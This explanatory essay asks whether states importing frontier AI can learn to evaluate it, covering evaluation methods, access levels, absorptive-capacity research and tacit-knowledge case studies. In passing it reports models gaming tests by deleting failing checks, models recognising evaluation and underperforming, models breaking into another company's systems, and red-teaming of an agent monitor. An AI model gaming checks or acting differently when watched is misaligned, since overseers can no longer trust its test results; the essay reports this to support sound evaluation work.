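# Can states that import frontier AI learn to evaluate it themselves?

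## What it takes to evaluate an imported AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at one year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and most other states buy from them. An importing state has a government and economy that rely on frontier models built by companies under another state's jurisdiction. An exporting state hosts frontier developers and can restrict what they supply abroad, as the United States did in 2026.

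A buyer can usually read the developer's own test results, and sometimes a report from outside testers, but most of those tests are in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), in English and then in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts, about 9%, in the other five languages. The evidence is thin because Gaikwad tested a single older model, used software both to translate the requests and to judge the answers, and had no Yoruba speaker check the Yoruba results. But the experiment took only about two hours on one laptop, and the reasoning behind it does not depend on the exact rate. A test built from a fixed list of harms cannot reveal a harm that is not on the list, and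 people who live where a government will deploy the model are more likely to notice what is missing.

National security is another reason. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that government evaluators can build sensitive information about threats into their tests. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, says that only authorised government bodies are allowed to run some of these tests. If an importing state leaves this work to the seller's government, it gets tests of the threats that worry that government and sees only the results that government chooses to release.

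An importing state also has to decide how far to trust the seller. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included tasks kept from the public, it looked about eight months behind. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek invented its numbers, and CAISI reproduced one of them, but the two had picked different tests. CAISI had fixed its list without regard to the results, which counts in its favour. However, it is an agency of a government whose companies compete with DeepSeek. A third country with no tests of its own has to choose which of them to believe without being able to check.

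### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A capability evaluation measures ability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a web server. Safeguard testing measures how hard a user must work to get harmful help despite the developer's protections, such as training the model to refuse and filtering out certain requests. A very able model with strong safeguards may be safer to deploy than a mediocre one with none, so a state that has measured only ability or only safeguards cannot tell how safe its model is to deploy.

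Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave, to find weaknesses before others exploit them. Evaluators use the term loosely. AISI's red teams, made up of experts in a field, test a model's abilities as well as its safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, treats red-teaming and safeguard testing as the same thing in its guide *Best Practice* (2026).

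An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices and safety claims against a standard. It assesses the company rather than a single model. Brundage and colleagues explain that this matters because a developer keeps many models and versions at once, so an auditor who examines only the public flagship can judge it correctly and still miss a riskier version in internal use.

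### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an importing state wants to know whether a new foreign model would help an inexperienced criminal break into its electricity company's network. Working evaluators have described the steps needed to find out, and some of those steps now have manuals. The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026, covers setting objectives, planning a test, drawing out a model's abilities, running the test, grading it and looking for errors. It leaves out how to build new tests, interpret results and red-team. These gaps show how young the field is, but they do not prove that the missing steps cannot be written down, and the NAAIMES network may cover some of them later. Earlier that year, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

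The team starts by choosing the threat: who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and where the model would fill the gap. AISI calls this risk modelling and holds that evaluators cannot turn scores into judgements about risk without it. If the team is concerned about novice attackers, its prompts should read like a novice's. This step depends on experience, and often on information about real attackers that no public manual contains.

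Next the team writes the tasks. For hacking, evaluators favour "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text, because a computer can check the answer. The tasks should range in difficulty, since a test that every model passes cannot show which is more capable, and partial marks help to show when a model nearly succeeded. At least some tasks should stay private, because later models may otherwise train on the answers. Where the real task would be too dangerous to attempt, the team needs a harmless substitute and some evidence that success at it predicts success at the real task. Anyone can learn the formats from published examples, but judging whether the tasks resemble an attack on an electricity company takes people who have defended or attacked one.

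Obtaining access to the model comes after that, and it depends on bargaining or law more than on technique.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and agent software. The agent software, which evaluators call scaffolding, lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again. AISI's evaluators also adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks and break its safeguards. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record every change and never to count a task used for tuning towards the reported score. By its rule of thumb, only 20 to 30% of the tasks go into that score, so a team that wants to report on 40 tasks should write between about 130 and 200. Evaluators cannot easily learn from a guide how to recognise when a model failed because it lacked a tool rather than the ability. In its early account, AISI said it had "a long way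 to go" before it could claim to elicit a model's full ability.

Running the test is the easiest step to learn from written instructions. AISI offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. Evaluators begin with small trial runs, keep full logs and note the exact version of the model. They also compare early scores with published ones, because a hosting company may serve a degraded copy of the model that overall scores do not reveal. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score for this reason.

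Some grading is routine. A computer can check a captured flag, and for open-ended answers evaluators often have a second model mark against a rubric that experts wrote, then compare a sample of its marks with human ones. But models sometimes score well by cheating, such as by finding the answer online or deleting the check they were failing, so somebody has to read the transcripts and recognise what happened.

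Most of the statistical methods are in textbooks. Newer refinements include a method by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) that estimates how hard each task is and where the variation in scores comes from.

The last step is judging what the results mean for decision-makers, and this is where experience matters most. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI noticed that the model had got stuck in the parts that simulate ordinary office computing, so the result was weak evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A minister who saw only the failure might have concluded that the model posed no threat to power stations.

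Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that certain frontier systems have done so and changed their behaviour, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. Researchers do not yet know how to measure this recognition when the model does not put it into words, or how much to discount a reassuring result.

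### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator who uses the public interface has the same access as any customer. That is enough to find out how the product treats local users, and if the model succeeds at a task, it proves that the model can do it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the response, or a cap on requests may have allowed too few attempts for a meaningful result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that results from this kind of testing also come after release, when harm may already have begun.

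A developer can instead offer an interface with the safeguards removed. This usually means switching off the filters and providing a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests. The evaluator can then tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing, and can estimate how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. The model may still fail a task because the evaluator did not try hard enough to get it to succeed. The questions also pass through the developer's machines, so the developer could learn what is on the test. AISI suggests guarantees that the developer will not log the questions.

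An evaluator who has the weights (the model's trained parameters) can inspect the model's internal workings and train it further to see what dangerous abilities surface. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered behaviour that questioning the model had missed entirely. These methods give the best available evidence that a model lacks an ability, though not proof. If the model is open-weight, the importing state needs nobody's permission to use them and can keep testing the same version for as long as it likes. But open-weight models may trail the best closed ones. DeepSeek V4, which is eight months behind, is still at the frontier by Brundage's definition, but a state that could test only models like it would have been studying the risks of the previous year's closed models. Developers of closed models can grant much of the same access on their own servers or premises.

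Auditors need a company's internal documents, including test results, descriptions of training data, incident reports and records of who approved a release. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much assurance they give. In the lowest grade, an auditor works for a few weeks with an interface and a few documents, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor can find glaring gaps but takes most of the company's statements on trust. An audit of the next grade takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. It can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits able to rule out deliberate deception were not yet feasible.

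How much evaluators can do depends on how much time they have. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with less than three weeks can seldom do more than reuse tests they already have.

Most outside testing still runs through an interface, but the deepest access so far puts evaluators inside the company, with roughly the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one person from METR, an American non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research,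 another American group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. In both cases, the evaluators came from the exporting state.

### Sixteen tasks out of forty

Back to the electricity company. The model solves 16 of the 40 reported tasks, so it scores 40%. If those tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks the team might have written, the standard error of the score is

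√(0.40 × 0.60 / 40) ≈ 0.077

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 15 percentage points. The team reports a range of 25% to 55%. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, argues against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks, because it assumes many independent samples. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 26% to 55% here, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Similarity between tasks matters more, because if the 40 tasks were really ten puzzles in four versions each, the margin could be as wide as 30 points.

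This arithmetic accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for whether the team got the best out of the model. Suppose the team stopped each attempt after 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and supplied only basic tools. A second team uses the same 40 tasks, allows 50 million tokens and adds software that helps the model keep track of its own work. The model now solves 30 tasks, or 75%, which is 20 points above the top of the first team's range, even though the first team calculated that range correctly. With 400 tasks and the same weak set-up, the first team would have reported 40%, give or take 5, which is more precise but still wrong. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about capability that omits how the evaluators elicited it is only a claim about a test configuration.

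Those two scores are invented, but AISI has measured effects of this kind. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at an 80% chance of success. Extra tokens do not help on every test; on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. The evaluator therefore has to check, for each test, whether the score was still rising when the attempts stopped and, if so, report it as a lower bound.

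Even experienced teams can understate a model's ability by limiting how many tokens it can use. CAISI limited DeepSeek V4's attempts at its hacking benchmark to 1 million tokens, by a weighted count, and applied the same controls to the American models. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so the same limit may understate some models more than others.

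Money is a fairly small obstacle here. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those prices, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost around $4,000, and no more than $24,000. The first team's problem was that it did not know the token limit mattered.

### Four levels of evaluation capacity

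States differ in how much of this work they can do. The yardstick below is this reference's own, and no official body uses it.

| Level | What the state can do | What that means for the 40-task test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge others' results | Ask about the token limit and treat 40% as a lower bound |
| 2 | Repeat known tests | Run the same tasks and see whether the model solves 16 again |
| 3 | Design new tests of released models | Write fresh tasks around its own electricity network and language |
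| 4 | Test unreleased models or audit developers | Run the tasks before the model goes on sale, or check the developer's own hacking tests against its files |

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a different scale but gives a rough idea of where governments stand. Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits. The assessment relied on public information, which is a better guide to whether an institution exists than to what its staff can do.

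Reaching a level can take skill, access and legal power, and a state can have any one of these without the others. A country may have excellent red-teamers at its universities who can reach only the public interface. A ministry may persuade a developer to supply a helpful-only model but have no staff who can build the scaffolding. A parliament may give a regulator the right to demand documents that the regulator cannot interpret. AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal guarantees of access that other jurisdictions often lack.

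The importance of each of these depends on the level. Anyone may read a published report, so level 1 depends almost entirely on skill. For open-weight models, access is not an obstacle up to and including level 3. Level 4 usually requires either the developer's consent or a law that the developer will obey, however good the staff are. A government can gain or lose access or legal power with a signature, but it has to learn the skill. An organisation's ability to learn from outsiders, which researchers call absorptive capacity, depends on what it already knows.

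## Absorptive capacity: what the research says

The research on absorptive capacity began with companies. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that companies do research partly to make discoveries and partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Economists had previously assumed that anyone could use a research finding for free once it leaked out, and therefore that a company had less reason to do research if its rivals did a lot.

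Their follow-up, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), explains why learning might work this way. People remember new things by connecting them to things they already know. In one experiment it cites, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first language. A brief introduction is not enough, because learners who stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next. By that reasoning, a civil servant who spends two days learning to run AISI's Inspect software and then returns to other work will remember little of it when the next model arrives.

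An organisation can also fail to learn even when some of its members have learned. Many organisations rely on a "gatekeeper", a person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. In a fast-moving field, where nobody knows which outside finding will matter or to whom, one gatekeeper is not enough. Staff also need to know who knows what. Their backgrounds should overlap only partly, because a team whose members all think alike tends to reject outside ideas.

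Hiring people who already have the knowledge helps an organisation only up to a point, according to Cohen and Levinthal. They cite evidence that new technical staff take a considerable time to become useful, because much of what they need to know about their employer is tacit, meaning that people know it but haven't put it into words. An experienced red-teamer who joins a government may know how to break a model but not which ministry would act on the result.

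### The model, with numbers

Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model fits the argument into one line:

z = M + g(θS + T)

Here z is what a company adds to its usable knowledge in a given period, and M is the research it does itself. S is its rivals' research, θ (theta) is the share of that research that spills over, and T is other public knowledge, such as university papers. The company can use only a fraction, g, of the outside knowledge in the brackets. This fraction, from 0 to 1, is its absorptive capacity, and it grows with M.

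Suppose an evaluation team does 10 units of research a year. Other teams do 200 units, half of which spills over, and there are 100 units of public knowledge, so 200 units are available from outside. If the team absorbs 2% of that (g = 0.02), it gains 4 units and ends up with 14. If it absorbs half (g = 0.5), it gains 100 and ends up with 110. If other institutes then publish another 100 units of free manuals and test software, the team gains 2 more units with the low g and 50 more with the high g.

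The team's own research adds to its knowledge directly and also helps it absorb other people's research. Suppose the team doubles M from 10 to 20, and this raises g from 0.05 to 0.10. Its total knowledge rises from 10 + 10 = 20 to 20 + 20 = 40. The ten extra units of work add 20 units of knowledge, half of them from other people's research.

In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) found two faults with this model. It makes g depend on the company's own research but not on anyone else's. It also implies that the harder a field is to learn, the more a company gains from its own research, with no upper limit. Leahy and Neary argue that the learning benefit should vanish both when anybody can absorb the knowledge without doing research and when nobody can absorb it even with research.

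An alternative formula by Kamien and Zang, which Leahy and Neary discuss, indicates the size of the effect. For two equal companies with complete spillover, the learning benefit adds 25% to the value of a company's own research when the difficulty is halfway up the scale, but only 9% when it is a tenth of the way from either end. In evaluation, running a finished test from a manual is near the easy end, so a team should gain less there from its own research than in elicitation or in judging what the results mean.

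The most worrying implication for a late starter is what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. A company that stops investing in a quickly moving field may never catch up. Without enough absorptive capacity, it doesn't understand the early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest in more. If it later decides to invest, it has to spend more to reach a given level of capacity, because it lacks the earlier knowledge on which the new knowledge builds. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned this from incentives and did not measure how often lockout happens.

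### Using what one has learned, and from whom

Zahra and George (2002), in a review also called *Absorptive capacity*, split the concept in two. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity is the ability to change what the organisation does as a result.

In a third *Absorptive Capacity* paper, Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) followed a British internet company of about 200 people whose experience shows the gap. The company had bought another firm, which they call Wizard, and found that Wizard was better at selling to existing customers. The training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's methods, while the sales manager wanted to keep cold-calling new customers. The training manager won, several salespeople left, including the sales manager, and within a year the training manager had left too. The company understood Wizard's methods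 well enough, but whether it used them depended on which manager won the argument over how the salespeople should work. The same thing could happen in a government whose evaluators find a serious fault in a model that the health ministry has already bought.

How much an organisation learns also depends on who it learns from. In 1998 Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin studied alliances in which pharmaceutical companies were trying to learn from biotechnology companies. The pharmaceutical companies learned more when the partners shared basic knowledge, ran themselves in similar ways and had scientists who published in the same places. These similarities explained learning better than the pharmaceutical companies' research spending did. On this view g depends on both organisations, since the same company may learn a lot from one partner and very little from another.

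Similarity can also limit learning, though, because a partner who knows the same things has nothing to teach. Schildt, Keil and Maula, in *The Temporal Effects of Relative and Firm-Level Absorptive Capacity on Interorganizational Learning*, tracked learning in alliances through the partners' citations of each other's patents. Learning rose and then fell over the life of an alliance. Technological similarity made only a modest difference at first, but moderate similarity substantially increased the flow of knowledge later on. For an importing state, this favours a teacher that is somewhat ahead of it and works on related problems, and a partnership that continues after the first workshop.

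### How good is the evidence?

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity, so they checked whether companies behaved as if it mattered. Their data covered 1,719 business units in 318 American firms between 1975 and 1977. They reasoned that an increase in useful outside knowledge should push companies to do more research of their own only when that knowledge is hard to absorb. Basic science is hard to absorb because it is not aimed at a company's needs. Research managers had rated the relevance of various sciences to their industry on a seven-point scale. In the main estimate, each extra point for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08% of sales.

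Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, because companies responded to it much as they did to the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this was because it was advancing so quickly, and AI today is presumably advancing even faster. They also found that knowledge from universities was associated with more in-house research than knowledge from equipment suppliers, which comes ready to use. A developer's own testing guide is like the knowledge from suppliers. Because it saves the buyer work, it may leave the buyer with little skill of its own.

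All of this evidence is indirect. The study shows that companies spent money in the pattern the theory predicts, but it does not show that the spending made them better at learning.

*Mapping the two faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen) studied productivity in industries across twelve countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. It found that research and development (R&D) was statistically and economically important both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leader. Education also mattered a good deal, and trade only a little. But *The return to the technological frontier* (Lehto, Böckerman and Huovari, 2011) found that in Finnish factories, the further a plant was behind its industry's best, the less its own R&D raised its productivity. Perhaps R&D helps those who are behind only when they have enough skill to build on. In any case, the Finnish result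 is a reason not to assume that the weakest states will gain most from each extra dollar spent on R&D.

The best-known study of poorer countries is *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth* (Lee, De Gregorio and Borensztein, 1994), which covered investment from industrial countries in 69 developing ones over two decades. Foreign investment did more for growth than domestic investment, but only where the population had a minimum level of education. This looks like absorptive capacity on a national scale, since foreign companies bring technology that people can learn from only if they have had enough schooling.

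The finding held up poorly when Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza (2022), in *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, estimated similar models on newer data. For 81 countries between 1970 and 1989, schooling appeared to strengthen the link between foreign investment and growth, with a coefficient of 1.45 and a standard error of 0.83. The 95% range runs from just below zero to about 3.1, so the effect could be large or absent. When they moved the window to 1975–94, with 96 countries, the coefficient fell to 1.03 and its standard error rose to 1.23, which is no evidence of an effect. In more recent periods, foreign investment was associated with faster growth in the average country, and the link was weaker where local conditions were better.

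One explanation from Bénétrix and colleagues is that multinational companies became able to coordinate production across borders from the 1990s, so they began placing simple tasks in poor countries and keeping the skilled work at home. A host country then needed less skill to attract a factory, and learned less from having one. Access to an AI model through a public interface looks like an extreme version of this, since almost anyone can use the model and using it reveals very little about how it works.

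Reverse causation is another problem, because investors prefer countries that were likely to grow anyway. Bénétrix and colleagues tried to address this by predicting investment from the geography of international capital flows, and concluded that reverse causation probably did not drive their results. Some recorded investment is also just companies moving profits to save tax, and nobody learns anything from that. Cleaner tests come from cases where some plants received training with their equipment and others did not, as with Soviet factories in China.

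A broader complaint is that researchers seldom say what they are measuring. Lane, Koka and Pathak's *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* reviewed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that the field had come to treat the concept as a thing whose existence could be taken for granted. Easterby-Smith and colleagues report that the review found only 64 papers that discussed the concept fully and four that seriously tried to extend it. Most studies also focused on R&D and neglected practical knowledge, such as how to manage people.

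Whether a country appears able to learn can depend on which measure a study uses. The technology-readiness index in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, covers 170 countries and ranks India third for R&D and 113th for skills. A study that measured absorptive capacity by R&D would put India among the countries best able to learn, and one that measured it by skills would put India in the bottom half.

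### From companies to states

Criscuolo and Narula (2002), in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, tried to extend the company model to countries. They argue that a country far behind the frontier can learn mostly from trade and foreign investors, but as it gets closer, it has to create knowledge itself and look for more abroad.

Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, give a simple formula for the same idea. A country's productivity growth is the sum of what it gets from its own innovation and what it gets from imitation, and the imitation part equals

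μ(1/a − 1)

where a is the country's productivity as a share of the leader's and μ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each year. With μ at 10%, a country at half the leader's level gains 10 percentage points of growth from imitation, and a country at 90% gains about 1.1. Borrowing takes a laggard a long way and then runs out. But μ may itself be lower for countries that are far behind, because they need more skilled people to close a wider gap. If it is 1%, the country at half the leader's level gains only one point and may never catch up.

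Skilled people also move. Aghion and Jaravel describe work on American states in which spending on research education raised growth more in the states nearest the frontier, and nearly 40% of that effect came from skilled workers moving in from less advanced states. A country that trains AI evaluators may likewise lose them to London or San Francisco.

The company studies are probably more relevant to a state evaluator than the growth regressions are, because national averages are a poor guide to a single office. An evaluation body needs perhaps a few dozen very good people, and a country with modest average schooling may well have them. The comparison with companies is still imperfect, because a government office that fails to learn has no customers to lose and may not discover the failure for years.

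### Forgetting, and the arithmetic of staff turnover

Organisations can also lose the knowledge they accumulate. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) estimated how quickly this happens from records of the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The yards needed fewer hours per ship as they gained experience, but recent experience reduced the hours much more than older experience did. The estimates implied that a yard kept about 75% of its accumulated knowledge from one month to the next. After a year without production, it would have had about 3% (0.75¹²) left.

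Peter Thompson later re-examined the Liberty ships with better data and found much slower forgetting, of roughly 5% a month. At that rate, a yard would keep a little over half its knowledge after an idle year. If the earlier estimate applied to a body that tests AI models only when a major one is released, the body would start almost from nothing each time, whereas at Thompson's rate it would only be out of practice.

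Argote and her co-workers did not find that labour turnover explained the loss. That may be because the yards had broken shipbuilding into simple, standard jobs, so a welder who left took little knowledge with them. Evaluation has fewer such jobs, and a small team may have only one person who can tell a real model failure from a badly built test.

Halving the rate at which staff leave can triple the number of competent staff. Suppose a body hires 10 people a year and each needs two years to become competent. If 30% of staff leave every year, 4.9 of each intake (10 × 0.7 × 0.7) remain after two years. The competent group stops growing when as many people leave it as join it each year, which happens at about 16 people (4.9 / 0.30). If 15% leave every year, 7.2 of each intake remain after two years, and the group stops growing at about 48 (7.2 / 0.15).

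| | 30% leave each year | 15% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Of 10 hired, still there after two years | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Competent staff five years after the first intake | 12 | 23 |
| Competent staff in the long run | 16 | 48 |
| Share of all staff who are competent | 49% | 72% |

Other remedies do less. With 30% leaving, the body would have to hire about 29 people a year to reach 48 competent staff. Cutting training from two years to one instead would give it only 23. If trainees leave at 15% and competent staff at 30%, the body ends up with 24 competent people, compared with 33 if those rates are reversed. A government with money for only one group should therefore spend it on keeping the people it has already trained. This calculation ignores differences in ability, and in a team this size, losing the best two people could matter more than the overall rate of departures.

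### What the theory predicts for a state evaluator

If the theory holds for states, an evaluation body should learn fastest where it grows out of related work, such as defending computer networks or assessing medicines. A body that started without such a base and was designing good new tests (level 3) within a year or two would be evidence against the theory. If it had done this by hiring experienced people, the evidence would count specifically against the claim that organisations cannot quickly buy the ability to learn.

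Practice should matter even at level 1. A state that has never run a test should be bad at judging other people's tests, and would probably not think to ask about the token limit in the electricity-company example. Free manuals and software should help states that already test models more than those that do not, widening the gap between them. Partnerships should work best when the teacher is a step or two ahead, and skills should fade where the work stops or trained staff keep leaving. Some bodies should have potential capacity but not realised capacity, because their evaluators understand a model's faults and the government buys it anyway.

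The model represents the seller's power through θ, the share of others' research that spills over. If the exporting state in the earlier example cut θ from 0.5 to zero, the outside knowledge available would fall from 200 units to 100. The team with a g of 0.02 would lose 2 units and the team with a g of 0.5 would lose 50. The most capable importing states should therefore lose the most knowledge when access is restricted, although they would still know more than the others.

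The theory makes conflicting predictions about states that start late. Lockout implies that each year of delay makes a given level more expensive to reach, while the imitation formula implies that a state far behind can catch up quickly by copying others. Comparing how long early and late starters took to reach the same level would test these predictions.

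## Lasers and sapphire: skills that written instructions did not carry

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his best-known statement of it: "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists could not explain how they keep their balance, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Polanyi thought much of science worked the same way. He also had a political motive. He feared that governments would try to plan research, and argued that they could never have the knowledge it depended on.

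The history of the cyclotron, an early atom-smashing machine, fits his view. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it in the 1930s, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from someone trained there. The sociologist Harry Collins later studied this kind of problem by finding out who had managed to copy a device or a measurement and how they had learned to do it.

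### A laser that nobody built from the paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Other groups had reached little more than half that pressure, because in denser gas the current tends to spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses of current too short for a spark to form and sent them across the laser rather than along it. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

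*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at these and, later, at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had seen internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and the visitors had to go back or call with more questions.

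Some of the gaps were deliberate. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because the visitors did not know what to ask.

But even an open laboratory could not pass on what it had not understood. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the metal had to be cut very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible, and Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

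Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. An importing state should be wary of learning evaluation from a consultant who has read every manual but never tested a model. The study is small, though, and Collins chose a new, experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. It shows that good written instructions can fail even among specialists, but not how often.

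### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a closer parallel to AI evaluation than laser building, because it concerns measurement. A laser builder knows something is wrong when there is no beam, but a bad measurement still produces a number, so the error can go unnoticed.

The quality factor, or Q, of a material describes how long it goes on ringing after something sets it vibrating. If a crystal vibrates f times a second and starts with amplitude A₀, its amplitude after t seconds is

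A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

The sapphire crystals in the study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At a Q of 400 million, the highest value Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve in size. At 50 million, roughly the highest anyone outside Moscow had measured, it would take less than five minutes.

Physicists cared about the difference because they were planning new gravitational-wave detectors, which need mirrors that add as little noise as possible. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the Russian measurement, but none succeeded for about twenty years, and some Western physicists doubted the result.

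To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder a few centimetres long in a loop of thread, pumps out the surrounding air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and follows the decay with a laser. The difficulty is that energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus)

Suppose the crystal's own Q is 400 million and the experimenter measures 50 million. The apparatus then has a Q of about 57 million, and seven-eighths of the lost energy is going into it. Barring a recording fault or fraud, clumsy work makes the reading too low and almost never too high.

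In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had told them. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a week with 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million. A piece of American sapphire gave a similar result.

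The Glasgow group had been missing two parts of Checkhov's technique. They had hung the crystal on long wires like those planned for the detectors, whereas Checkhov kept the thread as short as possible so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram for a simplified sketch. The Glasgow group had also pumped out air for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov halved that time and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, which left time for many more attempts.

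The thread mattered too. Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk. The Russians' book mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but no text could specify the right amount. Too much made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

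The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a figure.

### Trusting people before the result

After a few days in Moscow watching careful people at work, the Glasgow group became convinced that the Russians were right, though they had not yet seen a single high reading. Later, in Glasgow, Checkhov predicted that a change would make the reading worse, and it did. The group stayed confident even after the mistake about the sapphire he had left with them.

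Western physicists had some reason to doubt the Russian result. They did not know how to rank Russian research groups, and they could not tell whether Moscow had better methods or just better crystals. The Russians did nothing to correct the impression that their crystals might have been specially grown for military use. But the result broke no law of physics, and experimental mistakes were far more likely to lower Q than to raise it. Collins concludes that trust helped produce the successful repetition, since a group that doubted the result would have stopped sooner.

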